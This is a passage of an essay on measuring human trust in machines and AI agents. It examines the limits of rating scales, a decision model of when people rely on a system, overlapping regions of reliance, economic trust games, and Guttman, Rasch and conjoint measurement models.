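People may use the scale differently because they disagree about what "extremely" means or have different standards of comparison. A programmer used to compilers, which hardly ever make mistakes, may call an agent that is right 95% of the time unreliable, while one used to supervising interns may call it very reliable. People who give high marks to everything will also seem to trust a machine more on the three-item version, which has no negative statements to offset this habit.

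The same problem affects comparisons between different kinds of machine. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, people gave almost the same trust ratings to the car that seemed about to hit a pedestrian and to the chatbot that got simple facts wrong. Yet they rated the car's risk at 89 and the chatbot's at 46 on a scale from 0 to 100. They may have trusted both equally little, or they may have judged the car by the standards of cars and the chatbot by those of chatbots. In the second case, a 2 for the car does not indicate the same level of trust as a 2 for the chatbot.

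High reliability doesn't solve this. Larasati and colleagues assess the reliability of their questionnaire by checking whether people answer related statements alike and give similar answers when asked again. Ida and Tom could each be completely consistent in both ways and still mean different things by a 4.

Survey researchers sometimes ask everyone to rate the same short descriptions of fictional cases, to see who is generous and who is strict. If Tom gives a fictional agent a 3 and Ida gives it a 5, the researchers adjust the two people's other ratings accordingly. This works if both see the case the same way. That is doubtful for trust, because Tom may trust the agent less than Ida does rather than rate more strictly. The adjustment would then remove a real difference between them.

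Comparisons between groups are easier to defend than comparisons between individuals. If an experimenter randomly assigns people to a good or a bad system, generous and strict raters should be spread about evenly across both groups, so a large difference in ratings is unlikely to come from how people use the scale. The experiments with chatbots and phone plans can therefore show that failures lower trust, but not which of two participants who saw the same failure trusts the system more.

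Comparing one person's ratings with each other also avoids the problem, as long as the person keeps using the scale in the same way. If Tom tries a much better agent in March, though, he may start to reserve his 6s for agents like that one and mark his old agent down to a 4. A researcher who sees only the ratings would conclude that he has lost trust in the old agent, even though he may expect as much from it as he did in February. To check, the researcher could ask him in March to rate the old agent as he saw it in February. If he gives a 4 for that too, his standard has probably changed, unless he has forgotten what he thought then.

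## Why reliance in different tests does not rank trust

People use rating scales differently, so a researcher may prefer to watch whether they use a machine and ignore what they say about it. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) argues that questionnaires record how people perceive their own trust, whereas choosing to rely on a system "demonstrates trust, rather than rating the perception of trust". The paper doesn't treat reliance as the only correct measure, and recommends collecting self-reports too.

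When someone relies on a system, they show something about their opinion of it, but how much they show depends on what they could lose, how well they would have done the job themselves and how much work it would have been. A simple model of the choice makes this precise.

### When it pays to rely on a system

Suppose a job either succeeds or fails, and a person can leave it to a system or do it by hand. Success is worth G and failure costs L, whoever does the job. The person believes that the system will succeed with probability p, and that they would succeed themselves with probability q. Doing the job by hand also takes effort, which costs c in the same units as G and L. On average, the person can expect to gain

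relying: pG − (1 − p)L

doing it by hand: qG − (1 − q)L − c

Relying is better when the first amount is larger. Adding L to both amounts leaves p(G + L) on one side and q(G + L) − c on the other, and dividing by G + L gives the rule:

rely if p > q − c/(G + L)

The right-hand side is the person's threshold. The fraction c/(G + L) is how much worse than themselves they will let the system be in return for saving the effort. If little is at stake, the fraction is large, and a person may sensibly use a machine they consider much worse than themselves. As L grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero, until the person relies only on a system they expect to do about as well as they would. If the job takes no effort, the stakes don't matter, because a failure has the same consequences whoever causes it.

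The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, gives a simpler rule. He treats the decision to trust someone as a bet, and concludes that a person who neither likes nor dislikes risk should trust if

P/(1 − P) > L/G

where P is the chance that the other party is trustworthy. One of his examples is a manager at the London merchant bank Hambros, who arranged £200,000 for a Norwegian shipowner within minutes because of a phone call, without a contract. If the bank stood to gain £10,000 from the shipowner's future business (an invented figure), the manager was right to pay only if the chance of getting the money back was above about 95%.

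Coleman's rule has no q or c because the manager's alternative was to do nothing, at no cost. A plant operator who switches off an automatic pump still has to run it by hand. Coleman also uses "trust" for the act of putting resources at someone else's disposal, which is reliance in Lee and See's terms.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a criterion for whether a person or a machine should detect failures, based on how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the good and bad consequences of their decisions, and how common failures are. A designer choosing between them needs the actual error rates, but predicting whether an operator will rely on the machine requires knowing what the operator believes those rates to be, which may be wrong.

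### Ann, Ben and Cara

Three people consider using the same system for a job with G = 10. The table gives their beliefs, the effort the job would take them, and what the rule implies when a failure causes no loss and when it causes a loss of 90.

| | p | q | c | Threshold and choice at L = 0 | Threshold and choice at L = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.70, relies | 0.88, declines |
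| Ben | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.87, declines | 0.96, declines |
| Cara | 0.87 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.70, relies | 0.88, declines |

Suppose one researcher tests Ann and Ben with nothing to lose, and another tests Cara with 90 to lose. Ann's threshold is 0.90 − 2/10 = 0.70, so she relies on the system. Ben's is 0.97 − 1/10 = 0.87, so he declines. Cara's is 0.90 − 2/100 = 0.88, so she narrowly declines too. Ben and Cara both believe in the system more than Ann does, but only Ann relies on it in these tests.

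Cara declined because of the stakes and would have relied in Ann's test. Ben took the same test as Ann, so equal stakes would not have corrected the comparison between them. He declined because he is very good at the job and finds it easy. In the experiments on self-confidence, people with equal trust in a machine also used it to different extents.

If the researchers knew that Ann and Cara had the same q and c, they could infer from Ann's choice that her p is above 0.70 and from Cara's that hers is at most 0.88. These ranges overlap, so Ann might believe in the system more than Cara does, less than she does or just as much.

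Different results would have shown that Cara trusted the system more than Ann did. If Cara had relied on it with 90 to lose and Ann had declined with nothing to lose, Cara's p would be above 0.88 and Ann's no higher than 0.70. So unequal tests can rank two people when one relies in the harder test and the other declines in the easier one, provided that they are equally good at the job and find it equally tiring. A researcher who only observes that one person relied and another didn't can't count on getting that pattern, or on the two people being alike in those ways.

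### What a probability leaves out

The letter p stands in for trust here only to make the arithmetic possible. Lee and See's attitude also involves feelings, and even the beliefs behind it may not reduce to one probability. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argue that if trust were only an estimate of the chance of success, economists would be right to drop the word. They calculate a degree of trust from separate beliefs:

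degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Each factor is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the person believes that circumstances will allow the task, that the other party is able to do it, and that it actually will. Suppose one manager assigns 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and another assigns 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. Both products are 0.405, but the first manager thinks the assistant is capable and the task is hard, while the second thinks the task is easy and the assistant is less capable. Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that people may rely on someone in one of these cases and not in the other, even though they consider success equally likely. They argue from examples rather than experiments, but it's plausible that the two managers would behave differently, since one needs better conditions and the other needs a better assistant.

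They also think that people do not decide by expected gains alone. Trust comes in degrees, but a person either relies or doesn't, and people differ in how much risk they tolerate. Someone may have a limit of "acceptable damage" and refuse any arrangement that could exceed it, however unlikely the damage or large the reward. If the possible loss exceeds that limit, the person would refuse whether p was 0.60 or 0.99, so their refusal gives no information about p.

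In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) tested whether overall trust is enough to predict reliance. They recruited 400 people online to work with a simulated drone that searched for targets, mapped terrain and fought fires. In each scenario, participants could let the drone choose where to go or lose points by taking control themselves. Half believed another person was controlling the drone and half believed a robot was, but in both cases software controlled it, following the same policies.

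People who thought they were working with a person reported significantly more trust but did not delegate significantly more often, though a small difference could have gone undetected. The robot group provides better evidence, because a model that combined overall trust with people's views of the robot's capability and intentions predicted their decisions clearly better than overall trust alone. The effect of perceived intentions varied with the participant's own attitude to risk. People who preferred risky options were more likely to delegate if they thought the robot liked risk too, while cautious people were less likely to. The same belief could therefore raise one person's reliance and lower another's, so a researcher could not have inferred the belief from delegation rates alone.

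A driving experiment shows how researchers can model such differences. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, had 16 people drive through a simulated town, with construction zones along the way and automation that they could switch on or off as they liked. At some intersections, the drivers rated their trust, their mental workload and the risk of an accident from 0 to 100. In the model, a driver uses the automation if at least one of three conditions holds:

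trust > θ₁, or perceived risk < θ₂, or workload > θ₃

Each driver has their own values of θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. A trust rating of 70 may therefore be enough for one driver to use the automation but not for another. A driver with very little trust may still use it on a road that seems safe. For most drivers, trust, perceived risk or both accounted for the switches between manual and automatic driving. Workload accounted for them in only one driver, perhaps because nobody had a second task.

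The model fitted several drivers well, but this doesn't show that it would predict their next drive, because Jeevanandam and Jain chose the thresholds that best reproduced each driver's behaviour and then checked them on the same drive. Different thresholds also don't necessarily mean that drivers need different amounts of trust, because they may use the rating scale differently.

### Regions of reliance

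The argument against ranking people by their reliance in unequal tests doesn't depend on the formula. The situations in which a person could rely on a particular system can be plotted as points on a chart, with uncertainty increasing to the right and vulnerability increasing upwards. The points at which Ida would rely on the system make up her region of reliance. A test shows only whether one point is in that region.

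Kearns (2022) describes this kind of boundary in his philosophy thesis, *Contextual Trust*. He used to lend his car to a friend who had got his licence in a suburb. Then the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco and nearly hit oncoming traffic. Kearns still lets him drive alone in the suburbs, but not in the city or in torrential rain. He concludes that "Do you trust your friend to drive your car?" is too vague a question, because the answer depends on the conditions.

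We can sometimes rank people by their regions. If Ida would rely on the agent wherever Tom would, and in at least one other situation, her region contains his and she relies more widely. The same comparison works for one person over time. After the near-crash, Kearns would lend his car for fewer trips than before and for no new ones, so his region shrank regardless of whether rain matters more than traffic.

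But regions can also cross. The first two situations in this table involve a project that the programmers will soon delete, so a mistake would do little harm. The other two involve live customer records.

| Situation | Uncertainty | Vulnerability | Ida | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine job, throwaway project | Low | Low | Relies | Relies |
| Unfamiliar job, throwaway project | High | Low | Relies | Declines |
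| Routine job, live records | Low | High | Declines | Relies |
| Unfamiliar job, live records | High | High | Declines | Declines |

Ida likes to see what the agent can do, as long as it can't hurt anyone. Tom will trust a tool with important data once he has watched it do the same job fifty times, but he hates surprises, even when little is at stake. On the chart, Ida's region is wide and low, and Tom's is narrow and tall. They overlap at the lower left, and neither contains the other.

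Ida relies on the agent more than Tom does when a researcher tests both on an unfamiliar job in the throwaway project, but Tom relies on it more when both are tested on a routine job with live records. Each result is correct for its own test conditions, which are the same for both people. If the researcher instead tests Ida in the throwaway project and Tom with the live records, both rely on the agent and the results show no difference between them.

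Containment gives a partial order. It is transitive, because if Ida's region contains Tom's and Tom's contains Ann's, then Ida's contains Ann's. But it leaves some pairs of people unranked. An ordinal scale requires every pair to be comparable and the comparisons to be transitive, because it gives each person a number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

Giving Ida and Tom the same number would not work either. Suppose Nora relies on the agent wherever Ida does, and also lets it do routine jobs on a shared test server, where a mistake would be more serious than in the throwaway project but less serious than in the live records. Nora relies on the agent more widely than Ida, so she needs a higher number. But Nora would let the agent try an unfamiliar job in the throwaway project, which Tom would not, and Tom would let it handle live records, which Nora would not.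 If people who differ in this way got the same number, Ida's number would equal Tom's and Tom's would equal Nora's, so Ida and Nora would have the same number even though Nora relies on the agent more widely.

Computer security researchers already use partial orders for a different kind of trust. *Modelling Trust and Trusted Systems* (2026) deals with attestation, in which one computer gives another evidence about its state, such as a signature or a measurement of the system. In a worked example with six levels of trust, a valid signature without a measurement and a measurement without a signature are "incomparable", because neither gives all the guarantees of the other. A claim needs both to reach a higher level. In *Trust a Few* (2026), one set of assumptions behind a security protocol similarly ranks above another only if it contains all of the other's assumptions. These orders rank evidence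 and assumptions rather than anyone's attitude, but they show that researchers can use a partial order without first turning it into a score.

### What follows about trust itself

Reliance in different tests does not, in general, show who trusts a system more. A single fixed test can rank people by reliance under its own conditions. A test with one decision only separates those who relied on the system from those who didn't, while a test with many decisions can rank people by how often they relied on it. Treating either result as a ranking of trust also requires assuming that people do not differ much in skill, effort or tolerance for loss.

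Within a fixed test, reliance may track trust fairly closely. In an experiment with a robot, *When To Seek Help* (2024) asked people after each part of the task how much they trusted the robot and how much they had relied on it. Median reported reliance rose gradually with trust. But the fitted line started at 3.27 on the 11-point reliance scale, which suggests that people relied on the robot somewhat even when they trusted it very little. Both answers were self-reports from the same survey, so people who tend to give high ratings may have strengthened the relationship.

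Trust may still have an order even when reliance does not reveal it. In the example of Ann, Ben and Cara, Cara believes in the system most, followed by Ben and then Ann, but the researchers could not recover that order from what they saw. Crossing regions also do not prove that attitudes are only partially ordered. Ida may trust the agent exactly as much as Tom does and avoid live records because she would lose her job over a mistake. Someone who defines trust as a readiness to rely across many situations would have to accept that Ida and Tom have no definite order, but someone who defines it as an attitude would not.

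The usual doubts about behavioural measures therefore don't show that trust can't be measured on an ordinal scale. Scharowski and colleagues claim only that behavioural measures are less adequate than questionnaires for capturing a subjective attitude. Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) go further in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*. They argue that researchers can't interpret a 5 on a seven-point scale, or how it differs from a 6, without a model that connects trust to the context, including the risk. They also doubt comparisons between experimental conditions. But researchers could supply such a model, and Wei and co-authors' experiment with drones gives some reason to treat a single person's ratings as ordinal already.

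### Combining uncertainty and vulnerability into one score

When two people's regions cross, combining the two conditions into a single score gives a ranking that depends on how the conditions are weighted. Suppose that, on scales from 0 to 10, Ida accepts uncertainty up to 8 and vulnerability up to 3, while Tom accepts uncertainty up to 3 and vulnerability up to 7. With equal weights, Ida's average is 5.5 and Tom's is 5.0. If vulnerability counts for 60% and uncertainty for 40%, Ida gets 5.0 and Tom gets 5.4. Tom scores higher whenever the weight on vulnerability is above 5/9, or about 56%.

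The two calculations rank Ida and Tom differently only because the analyst chose different weights. Measuring the area of each region avoids explicit weights, but the ranking still depends on the scales the analyst chooses. If the regions are rectangles, Ida's area is 8 × 3 = 24 and Tom's is 3 × 7 = 21. If the analyst stretches the top of the vulnerability scale so that 7 becomes 9, the levels stay in the same order, but Tom's area becomes 27, which is larger than Ida's.

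Benk and colleagues, adapting an example from Chiou and Lee, ask how anyone can compare the same value of trust in an autonomous car when a failure causes a delay in one scenario and a passenger's death in another. To combine the two scenarios in one score, an analyst would have to decide how many delays equal a death. That decision would come from the analyst's own values, or perhaps from an insurance table, and not from the passengers' trust.

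Someone might object that the weights needn't be arbitrary, since probability and loss combine naturally into the expected loss. If everybody relied on the agent whenever the expected loss stayed below a personal limit, regions would never cross, and the limits would rank everyone by how widely they rely. With a limit of €5 for Ida and €8 for Tom, he would rely wherever she does. He would also accept a 1% chance of losing €600, an expected loss of €6, which she would refuse.

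This is a good reply, but it works only if people behave that way and agree on the odds. Someone with Castelfranchi and Falcone's limit on acceptable damage does not behave that way. They might accept a 50% chance of losing €10 but refuse a 0.1% chance of losing €5,000, although both have an expected loss of €5. Experiments that offer the same people several combinations of odds and stakes could show whether many people's regions cross. Even if the regions were nested, someone might have a higher limit because they have more money rather than because they trust the agent more.

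Weights can also come from the work that people have to do. Suppose 50% of a start-up's jobs are unfamiliar ones in throwaway projects, 30% are routine ones in such projects, 10% are routine ones on live records, and 10% are unfamiliar ones on live records. Ida would leave 80% of these jobs to the agent and Tom 40%. At a bank where routine jobs on live records make up 50% of the work and unfamiliar jobs in throwaway projects only 10%, with the other shares unchanged, Tom would leave 80% to the agent and Ida 40%. A manager at either company could use these figures to plan reviews or buy enough computing time. But if Ida and Tom both moved from the start-up to the bank, their order would reverse even if neither had changed their mind about the agent.

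## Designs that try to recover trust from choices

Like researchers who study automation, economists who study trust between strangers have to infer it from choices that may have other causes. Someone who hands money to a stranger may expect to get it back, but may also be generous or enjoy a gamble. Experimental economists have devised games that separate these motives. Psychologists have methods for placing people who take tests of different difficulty on one scale.

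### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced the standard game in 1995. As EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* describes it, two anonymous players each receive $10, and the first decides how much to send to the second. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player decides how much of the tripled amount to return. If the first player sends $5, the second receives $15. If the second then returns $7, the first ends with $12 and the second with $18. The second player could instead keep everything, leaving the first with $5.

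If both players cared only about their own money, the second would return nothing, and the first would expect this and send nothing. In the experiment by Berg and co-authors, 30 of the 32 first players sent something. *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004) reports that they sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66, so they lost money on average. When new players were shown these results, the first players among them still sent about as much ($5.36).

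Economists often treat the amount sent as a measure of trust. In Lee and See's terms, that amount measures reliance, but the game meets both of their conditions for trust because the sender doesn't know what the other player will do and can lose up to $10. All senders also face the same amounts, which removes one of the differences that make Ida's and Tom's choices hard to compare.

### Survey answers and play

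Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Trust*, tested whether people who say they trust others send more money. They surveyed 258 Harvard undergraduates, and three to four weeks later 196 of them played a version of the game. Senders had $15, the experimenters doubled the amount sent, and the partners met before playing.

Students who said that "most people can be trusted" sent only 22 cents more than those who said you can't be too careful. Only two of the survey's 12 attitude measures predicted the amount sent, and both were about strangers. Students who disagreed that "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent $2.21 more than those who agreed, and these two measures predicted play only when the partners were strangers. This fits Ajzen and Fishbein's finding that attitudes predict behaviour best when both have the same target.

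Students' past behaviour predicted the amount they sent somewhat better than their general opinions did. An index of how often they lent money, lent possessions and left their door unlocked correlated at .22 with the amount sent. The researchers also asked students how much they would pay for an experimenter to drop an envelope in a public place, with $10 inside and the student's address on the front. Students who trust passers-by to post the envelope should be willing to pay more. The amounts they offered to pay correlated at only .16 with the amounts they sent, so the two behavioural measures of trust hardly agreed.

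The answers to the general questions did predict how students behaved as receivers. An index of those answers had a correlation of .34 with the amount a student returned. Perhaps people who are trustworthy themselves assume that others are too.

Attitudes may still affect this kind of choice, despite the weak results for senders. Seventy-one per cent of senders sent the full $15, so the game could not measure differences among them. The standard error on the 22-cent difference was more than a dollar, so the true difference could easily have been $2 in either direction. Fehr and co-authors (2003) found the reverse pattern in a large sample of German households, where survey measures of trust correlated with what senders did but not with trustworthiness.

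### Separating trust from generosity

A sender may simply want the other player to have some money, especially when each dollar given up becomes three. Cox tested for this with three games. The first was the ordinary trust game, with $10 for each player. In the second, the receiver could not return anything, so the sender had no reason to expect money back. The third was a control for receivers, who got the same amounts as in the first game without anyone having chosen to send them.

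Senders gave $5.97 on average in the ordinary game. In a second game, where recipients could not send anything back, 19 of 30 senders still gave something, and the average was $3.63. That $3.63 reflects generosity, so only the difference of $2.34, about 39% of the amount sent in the ordinary game, is evidence of trust.

Cox has an exact criterion for a trusting choice. Suppose a person would send *b* dollars if nothing could come back. This is the amount that best satisfies their generosity. If they send *a* dollars in the ordinary game, then

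the choice shows trust if *a* > *b*

because they will regret having sent the extra money if the receiver keeps it all. Different people played the two games, though, so Cox could only compare group averages. To find out who was more trusting, a researcher would need both amounts from the same person.

One of the article's referees suggested that people might send less in the ordinary game because they would feel betrayed if the receiver kept the money. Cox replied that the comparison would then understate trust. Another referee questioned whether people apply the same preferences in all three games or follow a different rule of thumb in each. Cox left this question to later research, although the subtraction makes sense only if a person is equally generous in the two games being compared.

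*How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) repeated Cox's experiment online with people in the United States. Senders again gave less when receivers could not return any money. In the original experiment, receivers returned $4.94 when someone had chosen to send them money and $2.06 when nobody had, but in the replication the difference was not significant.

Few people would rely on a pump controller out of generosity, but they have other reasons besides trust, such as saving effort. An experimenter could copy Cox's second game by offering people a device that they know chooses at random. Suppose 60% of participants hand a job to a real decision aid and 35% hand it to the random device. The 35% presumably want to avoid the work, so only the difference of 25 percentage points depends on what people think of the aid.

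### The odds at which a person accepts the risk

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) asked people what odds they would need before they trusted someone. A player could take a sure $10 or let a partner decide whether they each got $15 or the player got $8 and the partner got $22.

The researchers asked each player for the lowest chance of a generous partner at which they would take the risk, which they called the player's minimum acceptable probability. If the share of generous partners in the session was at least that high, the player's own partner decided the outcome. Otherwise the player got the sure $10. Players therefore had no reason to misstate their number. For example, if the share turned out to be 50%, someone who would accept a 40% chance but said 60% would get the $10 instead of the gamble they wanted.

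The minimum acceptable probability depends on how the player values the three outcomes:

minimum probability = (value of sure outcome − value of bad outcome) / (value of good outcome − value of bad outcome)

A player who cares only about average winnings would ask for a probability of at least (10 − 8)/(15 − 8), or about 0.29. On average, players asked for 0.54 when a partner decided, 0.32 when a lottery decided and the second person received the same payments as before, and 0.37 when a lottery decided and there was no second person.

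Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the higher demand to betrayal, which makes losing to a selfish partner worse than losing to chance. If players otherwise value money in proportion to its amount, an answer of 0.54 means they treat the $8 as worth only about $4.10. The groups had only 25 to 31 players each, but *Betrayal Aversion*, a later study in six countries by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, also found that people generally demand better odds when a person decides the outcome than when chance does.

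The minimum acceptable probability is the lowest chance of success at which a person would rely on the agent. It doesn't measure trust, because it doesn't show what chance of success the person expects. Suppose Ida would let the agent change live customer records only if it had at least a 95% chance of success, and she thinks it has a 97% chance. Tom would accept 60% for his toy project but thinks the agent has only a 50% chance. Ida relies on the agent and Tom doesn't, even though her minimum is higher.

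A researcher can still use these numbers, together with the choices, to infer something about what people expect. If Ida relies on the agent, she must think its chance of success is at least 95%, and if Tom declines, he must think it is below 60%. The researcher can then rank their expectations even though they faced different stakes, without measuring their skill or the effort they would save. If Ida had declined at 95% and Tom had relied at 60%, their possible expectations would have overlapped, and the researcher could not have ranked them. Repeating the questions at other stakes could narrow the ranges. If Tom relies when he needs a 60% chance of success and declines when he needs 75%, his expectation lies between the two.

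This method works only if people can say what odds they need. In each of Bohnet and Zeckhauser's sessions, between one and three players misunderstood the rules at first, and the most common answer in the trust game was a round 0.75. The method also recovers an expected chance of success, which Castelfranchi and Falcone would say is only part of trust.

### Machines as partners

In Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo's *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (2025), people played the trust game with either another person or a machine whose choices had the same probabilities as a person's. Participants' beliefs about how their partner would behave did not differ between the two, but they trusted the machine more. Facial-expression software also detected more anger when participants were deciding whether to trust a person. If only a person can betray them, participants have more to lose with a human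 partner even when the money is the same.

Other games give the opposite result. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that people cooperated and trusted less in five games when they knew that ChatGPT was making the other player's decisions. They expected it to be selfish and less fair than a person. This is compatible with the result from Delle Foglie and colleagues, who kept expectations equal. A sender may give a machine less money because they have a lower opinion of it and expect it to keep the money, or may give it more only because they mind losing to a machine less than losing to a person.

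Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, measured trust in a chatbot with survey questions and a trust game played for real rewards. Their experiment had 2,400 participants in six countries. Some chatted with a version that had a human name, used emojis and varied its response speed, some with a warm version that asked friendly questions, and others with a plainer version. Overall, participants saw the most humanlike version as more human, but it did not increase trust everywhere, and features that increased trust in some countries could reduce it in others.

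Trust games with machines are probably of little use for measuring trust in most automation. The sender in such a game wonders whether the partner will want to return the money, not whether it can. Muir's plant operators mainly meant that a machine was competent when they said they trusted it, and a game about returning money does not test that kind of trust.

### Putting unequal tests in order

A researcher can use the differences between tests instead of making the tests equal. In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman described a scale on which anyone who passes a harder test also passes every easier one. When the scale is applied to reliance, a person passes a test by letting the system do the job. In this invented example, four programmers decide which jobs to leave to a coding agent.

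| | Fix a typo | Rewrite a module | Email a customer | Change live records | Jobs left to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| Finn | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Gita | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Hugo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |

These answers form a perfect Guttman scale, so knowing that Gita left three jobs to the agent is enough to work out which three. The people's regions of reliance are nested, so the number of jobs ranks them by how widely they rely on the agent. The ranking is only ordinal, because the step from rewriting a module to emailing a customer may be much larger than the step before it.

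The next table differs in one answer. Gita no longer lets the agent rewrite a module.

| | Fix a typo | Rewrite a module | Email a customer | Change live records | Jobs left to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| Finn | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Gita | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Hugo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |

Finn leaves the module to the agent but not the email, and Gita does the opposite, so no single ordering of the jobs fits both of them. Their having the same score doesn't mean that they rely on the agent equally widely.

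Real answers rarely fit the scale perfectly, so researchers count how many they would have to change. Here they would change one of 16, so the reproducibility is 15/16, or 94%. The second table therefore passes the usual minimum of 90%, which shows how lenient the rule is. Everybody let the agent fix the typo, so that column could not have contradicted the scale. Adding more jobs of that kind would raise the percentage without giving the researcher any information about Finn and Gita.

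Unequal tests can mislead even on a perfect Guttman scale. In the first table, Eva passes the test with the typo and Gita fails the one with the live records, although Gita is higher on the scale.

### Chances instead of certainties

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a more forgiving model in 1960. A person with a higher position on the scale doesn't always pass the easier test but is more likely to. Applied to reliance, it is

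chance of relying = 1/(1 + exp(−(t − d)))

where *t* is the person's trust and *d* is the difficulty of the test. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%.

Suppose Eva's trust is 0 and Gita's is 1. Eva takes an easy test of difficulty −1, so t − d = 1 and her chance of relying is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Gita takes a hard test of difficulty 2, so t − d = −1 and her chance is about 27%. Gita trusts the system more but is much less likely to rely on it. The chance that Eva relies and Gita declines, which would lead a researcher to rank them in the wrong order, is 0.73 × 0.73, or about 53%. The chance of the opposite result, which would give the right order, is about 7%.

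This problem disappears if the researcher knows the difficulties. Someone who relies in half the tests at difficulty 2 has trust of about 2, and someone who relies in half the tests at difficulty −1 has trust of about −1. The researcher can compare the two people even if they took none of the same tests.

The difficulties can come from people who take both tests. Among those who rely in only one of the two, the model predicts

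(number relying only in the easy test) / (number relying only in the hard test) = exp(difference in difficulty)

Each person's trust cancels out because it raises their odds of relying by the same factor in both tests. For the tests that Eva and Gita took, the difference is 3 and exp(3) is about 20, so the researcher should find about 20 people who rely only in the easy test for each one who relies only in the hard test. If nobody takes both kinds of test, and no other tests connect them, the researcher can't tell from the data whether Gita's group faced harder tests or trusted the system less.

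When the model fits, *t* is more than ordinal. A difference of 1 between two people multiplies the odds of relying by about 2.7 in every test, wherever they are on the scale. But researchers need many choices to estimate *t* precisely. With ten tests, the standard error of one person's *t* is at least 0.63, so a difference of 1 between Eva and Gita could easily be due to chance. Forty tests would halve the error, but people may change their minds about a system over that many tests, particularly if they see how it performs.

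A good fit to the model also doesn't show that *t* measures trust. Someone who is bad at a job or dislikes doing it may rely on a system more in every test. This would raise their *t* just as a better opinion of the system would, and the model would still fit perfectly. Adding a device that chooses at random, as in the adaptation of Cox's second game, would also help separate these causes. If Finn and Gita have the same *t* for the agent but Finn is much more willing to hand jobs to the random device, more of his reliance than of hers comes from wanting to avoid the work.

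### When uncertainty and vulnerability can be added

The Rasch model gives each test one difficulty but doesn't explain how uncertainty and vulnerability combine to produce that difficulty. *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (Luce and Tukey, 1964) sets out conditions under which the weights of such factors can be derived from the data instead of chosen by an analyst.

Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, needs only the order of the combinations. A researcher might vary how unfamiliar a job is and how much a mistake would cost, and rank the tests by how many people decline to rely on the system. If the order meets Luce and Tukey's conditions, it is possible to find a number *u* for each level of uncertainty and *v* for each level of vulnerability such that

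difficulty = u + v

reproduces the whole order. The numbers then form an interval scale for each factor, with a common unit, so it makes sense to say that a particular rise in uncertainty matters as much as a particular rise in the stakes.

The researcher must be able to compare every pair of tests, and the comparisons must be transitive. The two factors must also act independently. If an unfamiliar job is harder to hand over than a routine one when little is at stake, it must also be harder when a lot is at stake.

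A further condition, double cancellation, is less obvious. In this invented table, 1 is the easiest test and 9 is the hardest.

| | Small loss | Medium loss | Large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine job | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Slightly unfamiliar job | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Very unfamiliar job | 4 | 8 | 9 |

No choice of *u* and *v* can reproduce the order in the table, although the factors look independent because difficulty rises along every row and down every column. A slightly unfamiliar job with a small loss (3) is harder than a routine job with a medium loss (2), so going from routine to slightly unfamiliar must add more than going from a small loss to a medium one. A very unfamiliar job with a medium loss (8) is harder than a slightly unfamiliar job with a large loss (7), so the second step in unfamiliarity must also add more than the second step in loss. Together, the two steps in unfamiliarity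 should add more than the two steps in loss, making a very unfamiliar job with a small loss harder than a routine job with a large one, but in the table it is easier (4 compared with 5).

Luce and Tukey also require that a change in one factor can always offset a change in the other, and that no difference is infinitely large compared with another. Castelfranchi and Falcone describe a limit on acceptable damage. Someone with such a limit breaks the first requirement, because no improvement in the odds would make up for a possible loss beyond it.

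For people who decide by expected gains, even independence can fail. Under the rule applied to Ann, Ben and Cara, the advantage of relying is

(p − q)(G + L) + c

A larger possible loss (*L*) makes relying on the system less attractive if the system's chance of success (*p*) is lower than the person's (*q*), and more attractive if it is higher. Raising the stakes could therefore make a test harder when the job is unfamiliar to the system and easier when it is routine. A researcher can avoid this by using only jobs that everybody does better than the system, but that excludes many of the jobs people want automated.

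### Kaiser, Byrka and Hartig's case for behaviour

The best argument that behaviour can measure an attitude comes from *Reviving Campbell's Paradigm for Attitude Research* (2010), by Kaiser, Byrka and Hartig. They build on an idea of the psychologist Donald Campbell, who in 1963 reinterpreted a study of prejudice.

In the early 1930s, Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple. They visited about 250 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. When LaPiere later wrote to the owners, more than 90% of those who replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. Glaeser and colleagues cite the study as the classic example of attitudes that fail to predict behaviour.

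Campbell saw no inconsistency in refusing guests by letter but accepting them in person, because it is much harder to turn away a polite couple at the desk than to refuse imaginary guests in a letter. An owner who refuses only by letter is less prejudiced than one who also refuses in person, and more prejudiced than one who does neither. These three kinds of owner form a Guttman scale. An owner would be inconsistent if they turned the couple away in person and then offered by letter to accept them.

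Kaiser and co-authors generalise this with the Rasch model. People show how strong an attitude is by how much difficulty they overcome to act on it. Many people who care a little about the environment will recycle paper, but only those who care a great deal will give up their car. Saying that one cares is also a behaviour, and usually an easy one. On this view, people who praise the environment and then drive to work are not hypocrites, because someone with a moderate attitude would be expected to do the easy thing but not the hard one.

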